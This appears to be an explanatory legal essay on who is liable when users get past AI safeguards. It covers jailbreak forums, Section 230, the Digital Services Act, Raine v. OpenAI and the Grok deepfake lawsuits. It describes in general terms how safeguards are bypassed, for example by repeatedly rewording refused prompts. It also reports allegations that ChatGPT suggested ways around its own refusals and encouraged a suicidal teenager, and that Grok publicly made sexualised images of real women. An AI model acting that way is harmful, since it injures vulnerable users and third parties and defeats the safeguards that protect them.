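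Section 230 also has an exception for intellectual property, but it is more useful to developers than to victims. Suppose someone extracts a developer's hidden instructions to its model and posts them on the forum. If copyright protects the instructions, Section 230 does not block a copyright claim against the forum. It would block a claim under the federal trade secrets statute, because Congress specified in 2016 that this statute does not count as intellectual property law for such purposes. Any copyright in the jailbreak prompt that extracted the instructions belongs to whoever wrote the prompt, so the developer can't have it removed by claiming to own it.

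A victim can sometimes use copyright if she took the original photograph herself. The woman in the sari, for example, might have been able to send Reddit a copyright notice if the picture was a selfie, but not if someone else took it. Since May 2026 the Take It Down Act has offered a more direct remedy. It requires many platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. This duty covers images, including AI-made ones, but not the prompts that produced them, and a bikini picture may not be explicit enough to qualify.

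### When does a service help someone commit a wrong?

Even without Section 230, the woman would have to show that the forum had done something wrong. She could argue that it aided and abetted the wrongdoing, for which the leading case is *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023).

On New Year's Day 2017, a gunman killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul on behalf of ISIS. Relatives of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a statute that lets victims of terrorism recover damages from anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to an attack. They argued that the companies knew ISIS was using their services to recruit and raise money, had recommended its videos to users, and had done too little to stop it. The Supreme Court unanimously held that these allegations were not enough to make the companies liable, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds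 Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains.

In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court defined aiding and abetting as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing." The Court took its framework from a 1983 case about a woman who lived with a burglar and kept the accounts for his stolen goods. She claimed not to know where the goods came from. When he killed a man during a burglary, she had to pay damages for the death because she had knowingly helped to run the business and violence was a foreseeable part of it. The social media companies in *Taamneh*, by contrast, had given ISIS no special treatment. They had let it use services that were open to almost everyone, and then mostly failed to act.

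The Court also said, in a passage Courthouse News quotes, that the weaker the link between the defendant and the wrong, the more a claimant must show "intentional aid that substantially furthered the tort." The woman in the running example can show a closer link than the Alassaf family could, because the user copied the actual prompt from the forum, while nobody had shown that the Reina gunman used Twitter to plan his attack. But she would probably still lose, because the forum did not know about the user or her and treated the prompt like any other post.

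A forum owner might be less safe if he kept a section for requests to undress named women, answered technical questions there and rewarded the members who produced the best images. He would look much more like the burglar's bookkeeper than like Twitter. In *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court interpreted a terrorism statute, and state courts can apply their own rules on aiding a wrong. But the Court drew heavily on general principles, so other courts are likely to find its reasoning persuasive.

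In *Reynaldo Gonzalez, et al., PETITIONERS v. Google LLC* (2023), the US Supreme Court was also supposed to decide how far Section 230 protects recommendations. The case concerned a student whom ISIS gunmen had killed in Paris. The Court avoided the question because the family's claims looked likely to fail under *Taamneh* anyway. Its opinion notes that the Ninth Circuit had held that Section 230 did not bar claims that Google had shared advertising revenue with ISIS, although the Ninth Circuit rejected those claims for other reasons. Section 230 might likewise not protect a website that takes a commission on each jailbreak prompt from claims about those payments.

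### Cox v. Sony

The Supreme Court's next important ruling on whether services are liable for their users' wrongs concerned copyright. In 2013 and 2014, Sony and other record companies sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices of alleged music piracy by its customers. During that period, Cox closed only 32 accounts for repeated infringement but hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills, according to Ochoa (2026) in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

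In March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox. Seven justices held that a service is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended them to infringe. A claimant can prove that intent only by showing that the company encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it, meaning that the service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing about the infringement and continuing to serve the customer is not enough.

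Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but would have kept ordinary aiding and abetting as a third basis for liability. In her view, a court can sometimes infer intent from what a company knew when it acted. But Cox knew only that someone had used a particular connection to infringe, and that person could have been anyone in the house or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password.

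A forum's operator can see exactly which post a complaint is about but can't tell which readers will misuse the post. Under the majority's test in *Cox*, that uncertainty would hardly matter. A general jailbreak forum has many lawful uses, so it isn't tailored to wrongdoing, and Reddit did not advertise r/ChatGPTJailbreak as a place to make fake nudes. But *Cox* is about copyright, where the majority was reluctant to go beyond what Congress had written. A judge in an ordinary negligence or aiding case may borrow the reasoning but doesn't have to.

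Ochoa expects hosts to keep removing material after copyright notices despite the ruling. They can still face other copyright claims that do not depend on intent, and a 1998 statute protects them from those claims too if they promptly remove infringing material after a proper notice. A developer whose hidden instructions appear on an American forum therefore has a well-tested procedure for having them removed, while the woman depicted in a man's fake nudes has no equivalent procedure for the prompt he used to make them.

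### The Digital Services Act

In the European Union, Article 6 of the Digital Services Act exempts a host from liability for what its users store as long as it does not actually know that the content is illegal. To be exempt from a claim for damages, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it keeps the exemption only if it acts quickly to remove the content or block access. Losing the exemption does not automatically make the host liable, because a claimant must still identify a national law that the host has broken.

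Article 16 of the Digital Services Act requires hosts to provide an easy way to report illegal content electronically. Complainants must explain why the content is illegal and say exactly where it is. They must usually give their name and email address and confirm that they believe the complaint is accurate. A complaint gives the host actual knowledge only if a careful host could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination." The Act does not require hosts to monitor everything their users post.

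This works reasonably well for a fake nude of a named woman where the law bans such images, but badly for the prompt. The Act defines illegal content as information that breaks EU or national law "in itself or in relation to an activity." A claimant would argue under the second half that the prompt relates to the illegal activity of making the images. But the definition still requires the information to break some law, and in most cases no law bans text merely because a reader could use it to commit an offence. The Act's introductory notes give the comparable example of an eyewitness video of a crime, which isn't illegal just because it shows one, if the law allows people to record and share it.

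Even if the woman sent the forum a complete notice, with the address of the post and proof that her former colleague used the prompt, the forum might still be entitled to do nothing. Before concluding that it had to act, a moderator would have to work out whether the author meant to assist an offence under national criminal law, which sounds like a detailed legal examination. The answer is clearer if the author says what the prompt is for. A post offering to help readers undress their classmates might count as incitement or assistance in some countries, and a moderator could see the problem at once. The same post may be legal in other member states, and the host can then limit the block to the states where it is illegal.

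A photograph changes the platform's position again, because data protection law applies to it. In *Russmedia* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice considered a false advertisement on a Romanian website that presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her pictures and phone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but copies had already spread. The court held that the site was itself responsible for the personal data in its advertisements and could not use the hosting exemption to avoid that responsibility. It also expected the site to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them. Lawyers disagree about whether the ruling extends from marketplaces to discussion forums. If it does, Reddit would have faced a serious risk of liability in Europe over the sari thread, but not over a prompt posted alone, which contains no personal data.

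| What a member posts | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A general jailbreak prompt | The host may keep it or remove it | The same, in most cases |
| A prompt advertised for making fake nudes of classmates | Section 230 blocks most civil claims | The host risks losing its exemption after a clear notice, if national law bans the post |
| A photograph of a real woman and a request to undress her | Section 230 blocks most claims, but a copyright notice may work if she took the picture | Data protection law may apply as well as criminal law |
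| The finished fake nude | Many platforms must remove it within 48 hours of a valid request | The host must act quickly after a clear notice if the image is illegal |
| A developer's hidden instructions | The developer can send a copyright notice | The developer can send a notice if copyright protects them |

The Act also limits how a host may remove lawful posts. The host must apply its own rules carefully and fairly, and give an affected user a specific explanation that includes the facts behind its decision. On larger platforms, users have at least six months to challenge the decision through a free internal complaint. A reference to Rule 8 alone would give a European member little explanation for the removal of their posts, although Reddit may have told individual users more than it displayed on the page.

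Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks their services create, including illegal content and gender-based violence. If they fail to, the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. A regulator could therefore ask such a platform what it does about communities that share prompts for making fake nudes, even if every prompt is lawful.

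### Should hosts have to remove prompts?

The main argument for a duty to act is that hosts can do so easily. A moderator can delete a post in seconds, while a victim may need months and a court order just to learn who wrote it. Hosts may also know about a harmful prompt before anyone else, since members vote for the ones that work and complain about the ones that don't. Removal would probably stop some people too, because many who would copy a prompt from a popular forum would not look for it on an obscure server. It is hard to say how many people it would stop, particularly when WIRED could make bikini deepfakes with ordinary requests.

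Any duty that begins with a complaint has a serious timing problem. The woman in the running example could not have complained before the user made the images, because she didn't know the prompt existed. By then the post was about three months old, and other websites probably had copies. Removing the original might protect other women, but it would have been too late to protect her. A duty to find such prompts without a complaint could start sooner, but the forum would have to test every prompt on every popular model or delete them all, even though most would never have worked.

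Deletion also destroys evidence. Shen and colleagues, Fire and colleagues, and PromptTrend all relied on prompts posted where researchers could read them. Fire and colleagues could work out how long one method had gone unfixed because the original Reddit post had a date. The woman's lawyer would want the same kind of evidence against the developer. If the forum has deleted the post and its members have moved to a private Discord server, the woman will find it harder to prove that the developer should have known about the problem, and the developer will find it harder to learn about the next one.

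Developers might also misuse a right to demand removal. Sending a notice costs less than retraining a model, and a company could use one to hide an embarrassing flaw without fixing it. Every removal would raise the suspicion GitHub faced in 2021, when it took down exploit code for Exchange, a product of its owner, Microsoft. A violation of the developer's usage policy should therefore not be enough to have a prompt removed, since that policy may forbid plenty of lawful content.

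A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. The law could reasonably require hosts to remove a post, after a specific complaint, if it asks for sexual images of a real person whom it names or shows, or for material that is illegal to make. A moderator can recognise those posts by reading them, and hardly anyone needs them for research. The host should keep a private copy for a fixed period so that a victim or prosecutor can obtain it. In the United States, such a law would still have to survive a First Amendment challenge.

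General-purpose jailbreak prompts are better suited to the temporary restrictions that GitHub uses for attack code. If the researcher who warned the developer in April had also written to the forum, the forum could have hidden the post from the public, kept it available to researchers and asked the developer to respond. The user might still have found a copy by June, but the developer would have had a second warning, and the woman would have had a dated record of that warning.

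## Raine v. OpenAI: when the user who got past the safeguards is the one harmed

The woman in the running example never used the image generator, but sometimes the person harmed is the one who got past the safeguard. The developer can then blame that person, as OpenAI has done in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over the death of a sixteen-year-old boy. The case does not depend on a shared jailbreak prompt, but it tests whether a developer can defend itself by showing that the user bypassed its safeguards. If OpenAI wins on that point, developers could use the ruling against anyone who is harmed after copying a prompt from Reddit.

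### The complaint

Adam Raine, who lived in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) alleges that over thousands of chats, ChatGPT became his closest confidant, drew him away from his family, and gave him encouragement and information about suicide when it should have ended the conversation.

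The complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages for harmful content, flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The family says that OpenAI did not end the conversations or alert his parents, although it already had software that ended conversations over copyrighted material. According to the complaint, OpenAI's written rules required the model to refuse requests about self-harm but also to assume that users meant well. The complaint also cites test results that OpenAI published after Adam's death. GPT-4o, the model he had used, handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly every time when testers asked a single question, but only 73.5% of the time in longer conversations. The family infers that OpenAI had relied on single questions when it first tested the model.

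Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, pointed out in Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable* that the complaint itself makes clear that Adam repeatedly got past the model's safeguards. Ball also noted that the complaint barely mentions any attempts by the model to direct Adam to people who could help, and he assumed there had been many. The family says ChatGPT itself had suggested a way around its refusals. If a jury believes that, it will be hard for OpenAI to blame the bypass on Adam.

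The complaint contains seven claims. Two are for strict product liability and two for negligence, with one of each about ChatGPT's design and the other about missing warnings. A wrongful death claim covers the parents' own loss, and a "survival" claim covers what Adam could have recovered if he had lived. In the last claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law, the parents ask the court to order changes to ChatGPT, including refusals on self-harm "that cannot be circumvented." No developer could promise that, since every known safeguard fails some of the time. An order to end a conversation after a certain number of flagged messages would be much easier to obey and enforce.

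*Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, filed in October 2025, repeats the product liability and negligence claims and adds the family's allegation that OpenAI relaxed its rules on conversations about suicide before Adam died. If true, this would weaken any objection by OpenAI that Adam bypassed its safeguards, because the company had already loosened them itself.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded in November 2025 that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). It called his use unauthorised and unforeseeable. Its terms prohibited users from bypassing protective measures and required anyone under 18 to have a parent's consent. OpenAI also invoked Section 230.

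OpenAI also disputed causation. According to Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication, the company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It added that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before using the chatbot, and had told ChatGPT that people ignored his requests for help. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act."

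The hundred referrals help OpenAI show that it had a safeguard and that the safeguard often worked. They also help the family, because they show that the system detected the danger about a hundred times, and a jury may ask why it continued the conversation after the first ten.

The breach of terms gives OpenAI only a limited defense. California courts generally don't let a manufacturer use contract terms to escape strict liability when its product injures a consumer, and a minor can usually cancel a contract. OpenAI can still cite the terms as evidence that it told users not to bypass its safeguards. But the same clause is also evidence that OpenAI expected people to try, since companies don't usually ban conduct they haven't anticipated.

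### Thirty-three lawsuits

In February 2026 a judge grouped *Raine* with eleven similar cases so that one court could manage them together. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) records that OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. The Raines had filed first and had the most to lose from a delay. The order paused all twelve cases until the courts appointed a judge to manage them.

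*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers filed four more private suits in San Francisco on October 14, 2026, and expected them to join the group. By December 1, there were 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No published ruling in *Raine* appears to have decided the misuse defence or any of the other questions below.

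Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on October 14, each in their own state's courts, and Florida had sued in June. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. Some also allege that certain guardrails are easy to circumvent, according to Bernard and Hendrix. Misuse is a weak defense against the allegation of unfounded safety claims, because if OpenAI misled parents about how safe ChatGPT was, it did so when it made those claims, regardless of what their children typed later.

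### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability applies to products but generally not to services. OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its court filings, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

The leading ruling on chatbots comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal case in Florida in which a mother sued the maker of the companion app Character.AI over her son's suicide. The judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, including strict liability. The judge treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app," as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The company also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, but the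 judge was not prepared to hold that at that stage. Character.AI later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

The distinction is difficult to apply to a chatbot, because everything it does to a user it does in words. OpenAI can argue that the family is really complaining about what ChatGPT wrote. The family has a good reply about the safeguards: software that flags 377 messages and then does nothing is a mechanism, and one can criticise it without objecting to any particular sentence. The claim that ChatGPT was too warm and agreeable is closer to a complaint about expression.

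California's trial courts have often been more cautious, at least about social media. One held in 2023 that Facebook was more like a service than a product. Another judge, in the state's large group of social media cases, dismissed the product liability claims that year but let negligence go ahead, as *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024) recounts. A federal judge handling similar cases considered each feature separately rather than classifying whole platforms.

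If the Raines lose this argument, they could still pursue a negligence claim. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* describes a California trial in which a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in March 2026. But the family would lose strict liability's more favorable burden of proof and the chance to use the parental controls OpenAI announced after the lawsuit as evidence of a defect. California's rules of evidence generally bar claimants from using a later improvement to prove negligence, but the state's supreme court decided in 1974 that claimants can use one to prove that a product was defective.

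### Two tests for a defective design

California has two tests for design defects, and a claimant needs to satisfy only one. Under the first, a design is defective if the product, used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way, is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, it is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits.

The family says that no reasonable consumer would expect a chatbot to befriend a child and then help him plan his death. That is a powerful argument, but the California Supreme Court has limited the consumer expectations test to cases where people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. OpenAI can argue that ordinary people have no settled expectation about how a language model will respond to someone trying to get around its rules. That argument is weaker now that many people have seen jailbreaks on social media, but having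 seen them, consumers may expect safeguards to fail.

The second test suits a dispute about safeguards better. Once the claimant shows that the design helped cause the injury, a California manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider the likelihood and severity of the harm, and the feasibility, cost and drawbacks of a safer design. The family proposes a design that automatically ends conversations about suicide. OpenAI could answer that cutting off a person in crisis may itself be dangerous, and that strict rules would also block novelists, nurses and people who want to talk about a friend. These are serious objections to ending every such conversation, but weaker ones to intervening in some form after several hundred warnings about one account.

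Developers may also argue that nobody can trace a particular answer to a particular design decision, since no programmer wrote the answer. National Law Review suggests that this could make the usual analysis of safer designs hard to apply, and quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, on how little anyone understands about why a model produces the words it does. The argument has some force against a claim about the model's tone, but little against a claim that OpenAI should have made its moderation software's flags trigger some action, because that software is separate from the model and engineers decide what happens when it flags something.

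How hard a safeguard is to bypass affects both tests. If a teenager can do it easily, jurors will probably think that the safeguard was poor and that OpenAI could have afforded a better one. They may instead conclude that OpenAI had done what it reasonably could if the bypass took an expert several weeks.

### Failure to warn

A manufacturer must warn consumers about dangers that it knew about or could have known about from the scientific knowledge available at the time. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to warn about several dangers, including emotional dependence and "the ease of circumventing" ChatGPT's safety features.

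A warning that the safeguards are easy to defeat would mostly have been for parents. A mother who believes that a chatbot will refuse to discuss suicide has little reason to check her son's conversations, but she might check them if the company told her that teenagers often get round the refusals. The company could give that warning without explaining how they do it.

The family must also prove that a warning would have made a difference, which is often the hardest part of such claims. Adam's parents allege in the complaint that they would have prevented or monitored his use. OpenAI will probably ask whether they would have read the warning, given how few people read its terms.

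Warnings have helped OpenAI before. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued after ChatGPT falsely connected him with embezzlement. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI partly because the company had told users that ChatGPT could be wrong, and partly because its work on reducing such errors showed that it had not been negligent. Similar reasoning about negligence could help a developer that has worked hard on its safeguards. But a warning about factual mistakes would help OpenAI less in *Raine*, because it does not cover the risk that a chatbot may encourage a suicidal child.

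### When misuse is a complete defence

Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence only if the defendant proves that it was so extraordinary that the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen it, and that it can be treated as the sole cause of the harm. Misuse that falls short of this may reduce the damages but doesn't defeat the claim.

That makes the word "unforeseeable" in OpenAI's answer very important and hard to defend. By the time Adam started using ChatGPT, users had been posting jailbreak prompts for almost two years, and OpenAI had openly encouraged people to test the chatbot's limits. The company banned bypasses in its terms and hired testers to look for them. It would have to argue that a bypass was unforeseeable even though it had spent money trying to prevent one.

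OpenAI's better argument is that it could foresee that some users would get past some safeguards, but perhaps not that this boy would do so, in this way, over several months. Courts do not usually require that much detail. A company that sells a saw with a removable guard can foresee that somebody will remove it, even if it can't predict who or how. In *Raine* the details are foreseeable too, since *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* quotes Altman as acknowledging that teenagers use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach."

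A developer that knows people are trying thousands of publicly shared prompts should foresee that one will eventually get past its safeguards. It might argue that PromptTrend found very few of these prompts worked, and that it can't be expected to know which ones do. This is a fair reason for not having blocked a particular prompt by a particular day, but it doesn't make the bypass extraordinary. The defence that a bypass was unforeseeable has more chance when a user invents a new and difficult technique, or puts the output to a use that nobody had thought of. Even then, OpenAI would have to persuade the jury that the technique was the only cause, which it could hardly do if its own software had flagged the conversations.

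The date used to judge the product also favours claimants. Product liability law generally assesses a product as it was when it left the manufacturer. ChatGPT never really leaves OpenAI, which runs it on its own servers and can change it at any time. A court could therefore reasonably judge what OpenAI should have foreseen at the date of each conversation, by which time it may have learned of many more bypasses than it knew of at launch. A company that releases a model for download has a stronger case for being judged by what it should have foreseen at release.

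None of this makes the developer liable for every bypass. Jess Miers, a lawyer who specialises in internet law, told Reason magazine that it is "hard to justify holding companies liable" when a user deliberately circumvents reasonable safeguards. Courts can accept her view without calling the bypass unforeseeable. If the safeguards were reasonable, the negligence claim should fail, and the product will often pass the risk-benefit test. The dispute is then about the quality of the safeguards, as it should be. A broad misuse defence would let a developer with hopeless safeguards win as easily as one with good ones, provided the user had broken the rules.

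| Claim | What the family must show | How the bypass matters |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, design | ChatGPT was a product, and its design failed one of the two tests | As a complete defence only if it was unforeseeable and the sole cause; otherwise as evidence about the safeguard |
| Strict liability, warnings | OpenAI left out a danger that it knew of or could have known of | An easy bypass may be one of those dangers |
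| Negligence, design and warnings | OpenAI failed to take reasonable care | It may show that the safeguard was careless, or that OpenAI did what it could |
| Unfair competition | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | Very little, if the practice was misleading parents |

### Suicide and causation

OpenAI has another defence that does not depend on Adam having bypassed the safeguards. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court said that a careless defendant is generally not liable for a suicide if the person understood what he was doing and could have stopped himself. The defendant may be liable if his conduct produced an impulse that the person could not control. In 1988 the state's supreme court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to send him to a psychiatrist.

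The Raines can distinguish both cases. In 1988 the court rejected a duty to get someone help, but the Raines also allege that ChatGPT actively encouraged Adam's suicide. It would also be strange if the event that a safeguard exists to prevent always excused OpenAI. OpenAI's evidence about Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts raises a harder factual question, because jurors will have to decide how much ChatGPT contributed. In California the family has to prove that the design was a substantial factor in his death, but not that it was the only one.

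### The user's share of the blame

If misuse isn't a complete defence, it may still reduce the damages under comparative fault. California applies this rule to strict liability as well as negligence, and in a wrongful death case the dead person's share of the fault reduces what the family receives.

If a jury values the loss at $10 million and assigns 40% of the blame to the user, the family receives $6 million. If the user's share were 60%, the family would still receive $4 million, because California doesn't bar claimants from recovering when they are mostly to blame. In Florida, where *Garcia* arose, a claimant who is more than 50% to blame for a negligent injury generally gets nothing, so a developer would be much better off there if the user had worked hard to get past its safeguards.

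The calculation changes if the user copied the prompt from someone else. Suppose the jury assigns 40% of the fault to the user, 10% to the prompt author and 50% to the developer. Suppose also that $2 million of the $10 million is for financial losses and $8 million is for losses such as grief and companionship. In California, either defendant can be made to pay all the financial losses left after subtracting the user's share, or $1.2 million. For the other losses, each pays only its own percentage, so the developer owes $4 million and the author $800,000. The developer could have to pay $5.2 million, and the family would probably never collect the author's $800,000. Developers will therefore have a financial reason to blame prompt authors, even anonymous ones whom nobody can find.

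A user's youth should lower his share of the blame, because California compares a child's conduct with that of a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience. A jury might assign 40% to an adult who deliberately defeats a safeguard and ignores a hundred suggestions to get help, but only 15% to a sixteen-year-old in distress who does the same. The 15% share would reduce a $10 million award to $8.5 million. The law doesn't set a fixed reduction for age, however, and sixteen is old enough that a jury could still assign a substantial share.

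OpenAI may argue that a sixteen-year-old needed a parent's consent to use ChatGPT. That could shift some of the blame to his parents, whose carelessness would reduce their damages. But the state lawsuits point out that OpenAI had rated its app 12+ or 13+, so it can't easily claim to be surprised by teenage users. If the family is right that ChatGPT suggested how to get around its own refusals, the teenager's share of the blame should be smaller still.

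A court might also assign him no share of the fault. Some American courts refuse to reduce damages for a suicide when the defendant, such as a psychiatric hospital, had taken on the job of preventing it. OpenAI would answer that, unlike a hospital, it never had custody of anyone. That seems right for most users, but less obviously right for one whose account the company's software had flagged hundreds of times. Still, extending the hospital rule that far would be a big step.

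### Does Section 230 cover what a model writes?

To use Section 230 as a defense, OpenAI has to show that someone else provided ChatGPT's answers. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), by Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley, uses wrongful death as one of its examples and argues that AI should not have blanket immunity, because the answer depends on how a system produces its text. A system that finds and quotes a web page is like a search engine. A chatbot that composes a new answer to a distressed teenager has a much weaker claim to be passing on someone else's words, even though it learned to write from other people's text. The paper also warns that claimants would face many other obstacles without Section 230. In *Raine*, these include the arguments about duty and causation.

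OpenAI could try to use the bypass here as well, by arguing that the user provided the output because the user's prompt produced it. Eric Goldman, a law professor quoted in Reason, has suggested that the law might come to treat the model and the person prompting it as co-creators. That would not be enough for immunity, because the statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as a provider of it. OpenAI's argument would work if ChatGPT had only repeated what Adam wrote or corrected his spelling.

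Recent rulings lean against immunity, but none of the best-known ones settles the question for chatbots. The *Garcia* ruling addressed product liability and free speech because Character.AI did not rely on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss. In *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), victims of a share fraud sued over advertisements that Meta's AI tools had allegedly helped the fraudsters improve. A federal judge in California decided that Section 230 did not protect Meta at that stage (*Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, 2026). *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, says that on one reading, anything new that a model writes falls outside the statute. If that is correct, immunity is easier to reject in *Raine* than in *Bouck*, since Meta's tools only reworked advertisements that other people had supplied.

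The ruling is limited because the judge had to assume that the claimants' allegations were true and because it does not bind other courts, as the law firm Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) notes. The same federal court held in 2024 that a platform keeps its protection when it uses AI to moderate other people's posts, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*. The two decisions are consistent, because an AI moderator decides whether to remove a post and doesn't write it. Stan's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026) overstates what *Garcia* and *Bouck* decided when it says that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) says more carefully that courts are becoming more reluctant to apply the protection when a company asks them to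 dismiss a case early.

One argument against immunity, suggested by Stanford Law School, is that a company that publishes a detailed account of how it shapes and filters its model's answers will struggle to present itself as neutral. That is true, but if a court denied immunity because of safety training, the developer that did the least training would have the best claim to immunity. Judges can avoid that result by asking who composed the words, because the answer doesn't depend on the model's safeguards.

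## Grok and ChatGPT images: harm to third parties and the duty to fix a known bypass

OpenAI can argue that Adam Raine shared the blame for his own death, but a developer can't say the same of a woman whose former colleague creates a fake nude of her, because she never used the system. Claims by people in her position reached the courts in January 2026, after the chatbot Grok had made huge numbers of sexualised pictures of real people. Most of Grok's users seem to have got them simply by asking. That summer, however, researchers disclosed a prompt that got past ChatGPT's image safeguards, and altered versions kept working after OpenAI tried to block it.

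### The Grok images

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and owns the social network X. xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026 and has changed its name twice since. From December 24, 2025, any X user could tag Grok in a reply to someone's photograph and ask for changes, and Grok would post the result publicly. Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which began *Doe v. xAI*, alleges that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. It cites a New York Times estimate that at least 1.8 million of them sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that there were about three million sexualised images, but its figure came from a statistical model and included images of men and children.

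X blamed the users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that X's safety account said anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. That warning didn't cover images that are humiliating but legal, which may include a picture of a clothed woman changed to show her in a bikini. Musk made a similar threat. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) points out that he had earlier asked Grok to put his own head on a picture of a man in a bikini and called the result "perfect." This is poor evidence that he encouraged people to undress strangers, but it helps show that he knew what the feature could do.

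On January 8, xAI limited image editing on X to paying subscribers. Researchers estimated the next day that Grok was still making 1,500 sexualised deepfakes an hour, according to the complaint. A week later xAI announced that Grok would stop editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes, but only in some places. The complaint says the change reduced such images in the United Kingdom but not in the United States.

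Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, and prosecutors in Paris and the attorney general of California opened investigations. The European Commission opened its own on January 26, and the EU later agreed to ban AI systems that make such images. In November, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that both states accuse the companies of misleading consumers about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also claims that the weak safeguards themselves violate its trade practices law. Under that theory, weak safeguards could violate consumer law even if the company had promised nothing about them.

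Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on January 12. It can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) explained that the regulator could not investigate the separate Grok app for creating illegal images. The Act mainly covers what users share with one another. If a chatbot makes a picture for one person without searching the internet, the Act generally applies only if the picture is pornographic, in which case it requires age checks. Ofcom would face the same obstacle with the man in the running example, who made his images privately. By October it had narrowed the X case to the company's duties on illegal content, and Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports no findings yet.

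### Plain requests and bypasses

Users made most of the Grok images in *Doe* without a jailbreak. The complaint quotes instructions that xAI had published for Grok, under which it had "no restrictions on adult sexual content" unless a policy provided otherwise. If xAI had set up the system that way, a user who asked Grok to put a stranger in a bikini bypassed no safeguard. xAI could hardly blame a bypass, and the dispute would be about why there was no safeguard.

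xAI tells a different story in a case that it brought itself. In July 2026 it sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Brittain (2026), in *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'*, reports that xAI accuses him of using ordinary photographs of adults and children to make sexual images. xAI alleges that he opened several accounts under false names, that Grok refused his prompts, and that he kept changing them to get around its moderation, according to The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. The company calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control," as Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026) notes.

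Both accounts may be accurate, since Grok could have had a safeguard against child abuse images and almost none against bikini pictures of adults. But xAI's account of Harwood's persistence could also help his victims, because repeated refusals, like ChatGPT's hundred referrals in *Raine*, would show that the system had detected the danger and still let him continue.

### *Doe v. xAI*

Jane Doe, who lives in South Carolina, posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, on January 2, 2026. The next morning she found that Grok had posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. She reported it to X, which at first refused to remove it but took it down on the third day, after more than 100 people had seen it. She missed about five hours of unpaid work. Her complaint, filed on January 23, seeks damages for everyone in the United States whom Grok had depicted this way.

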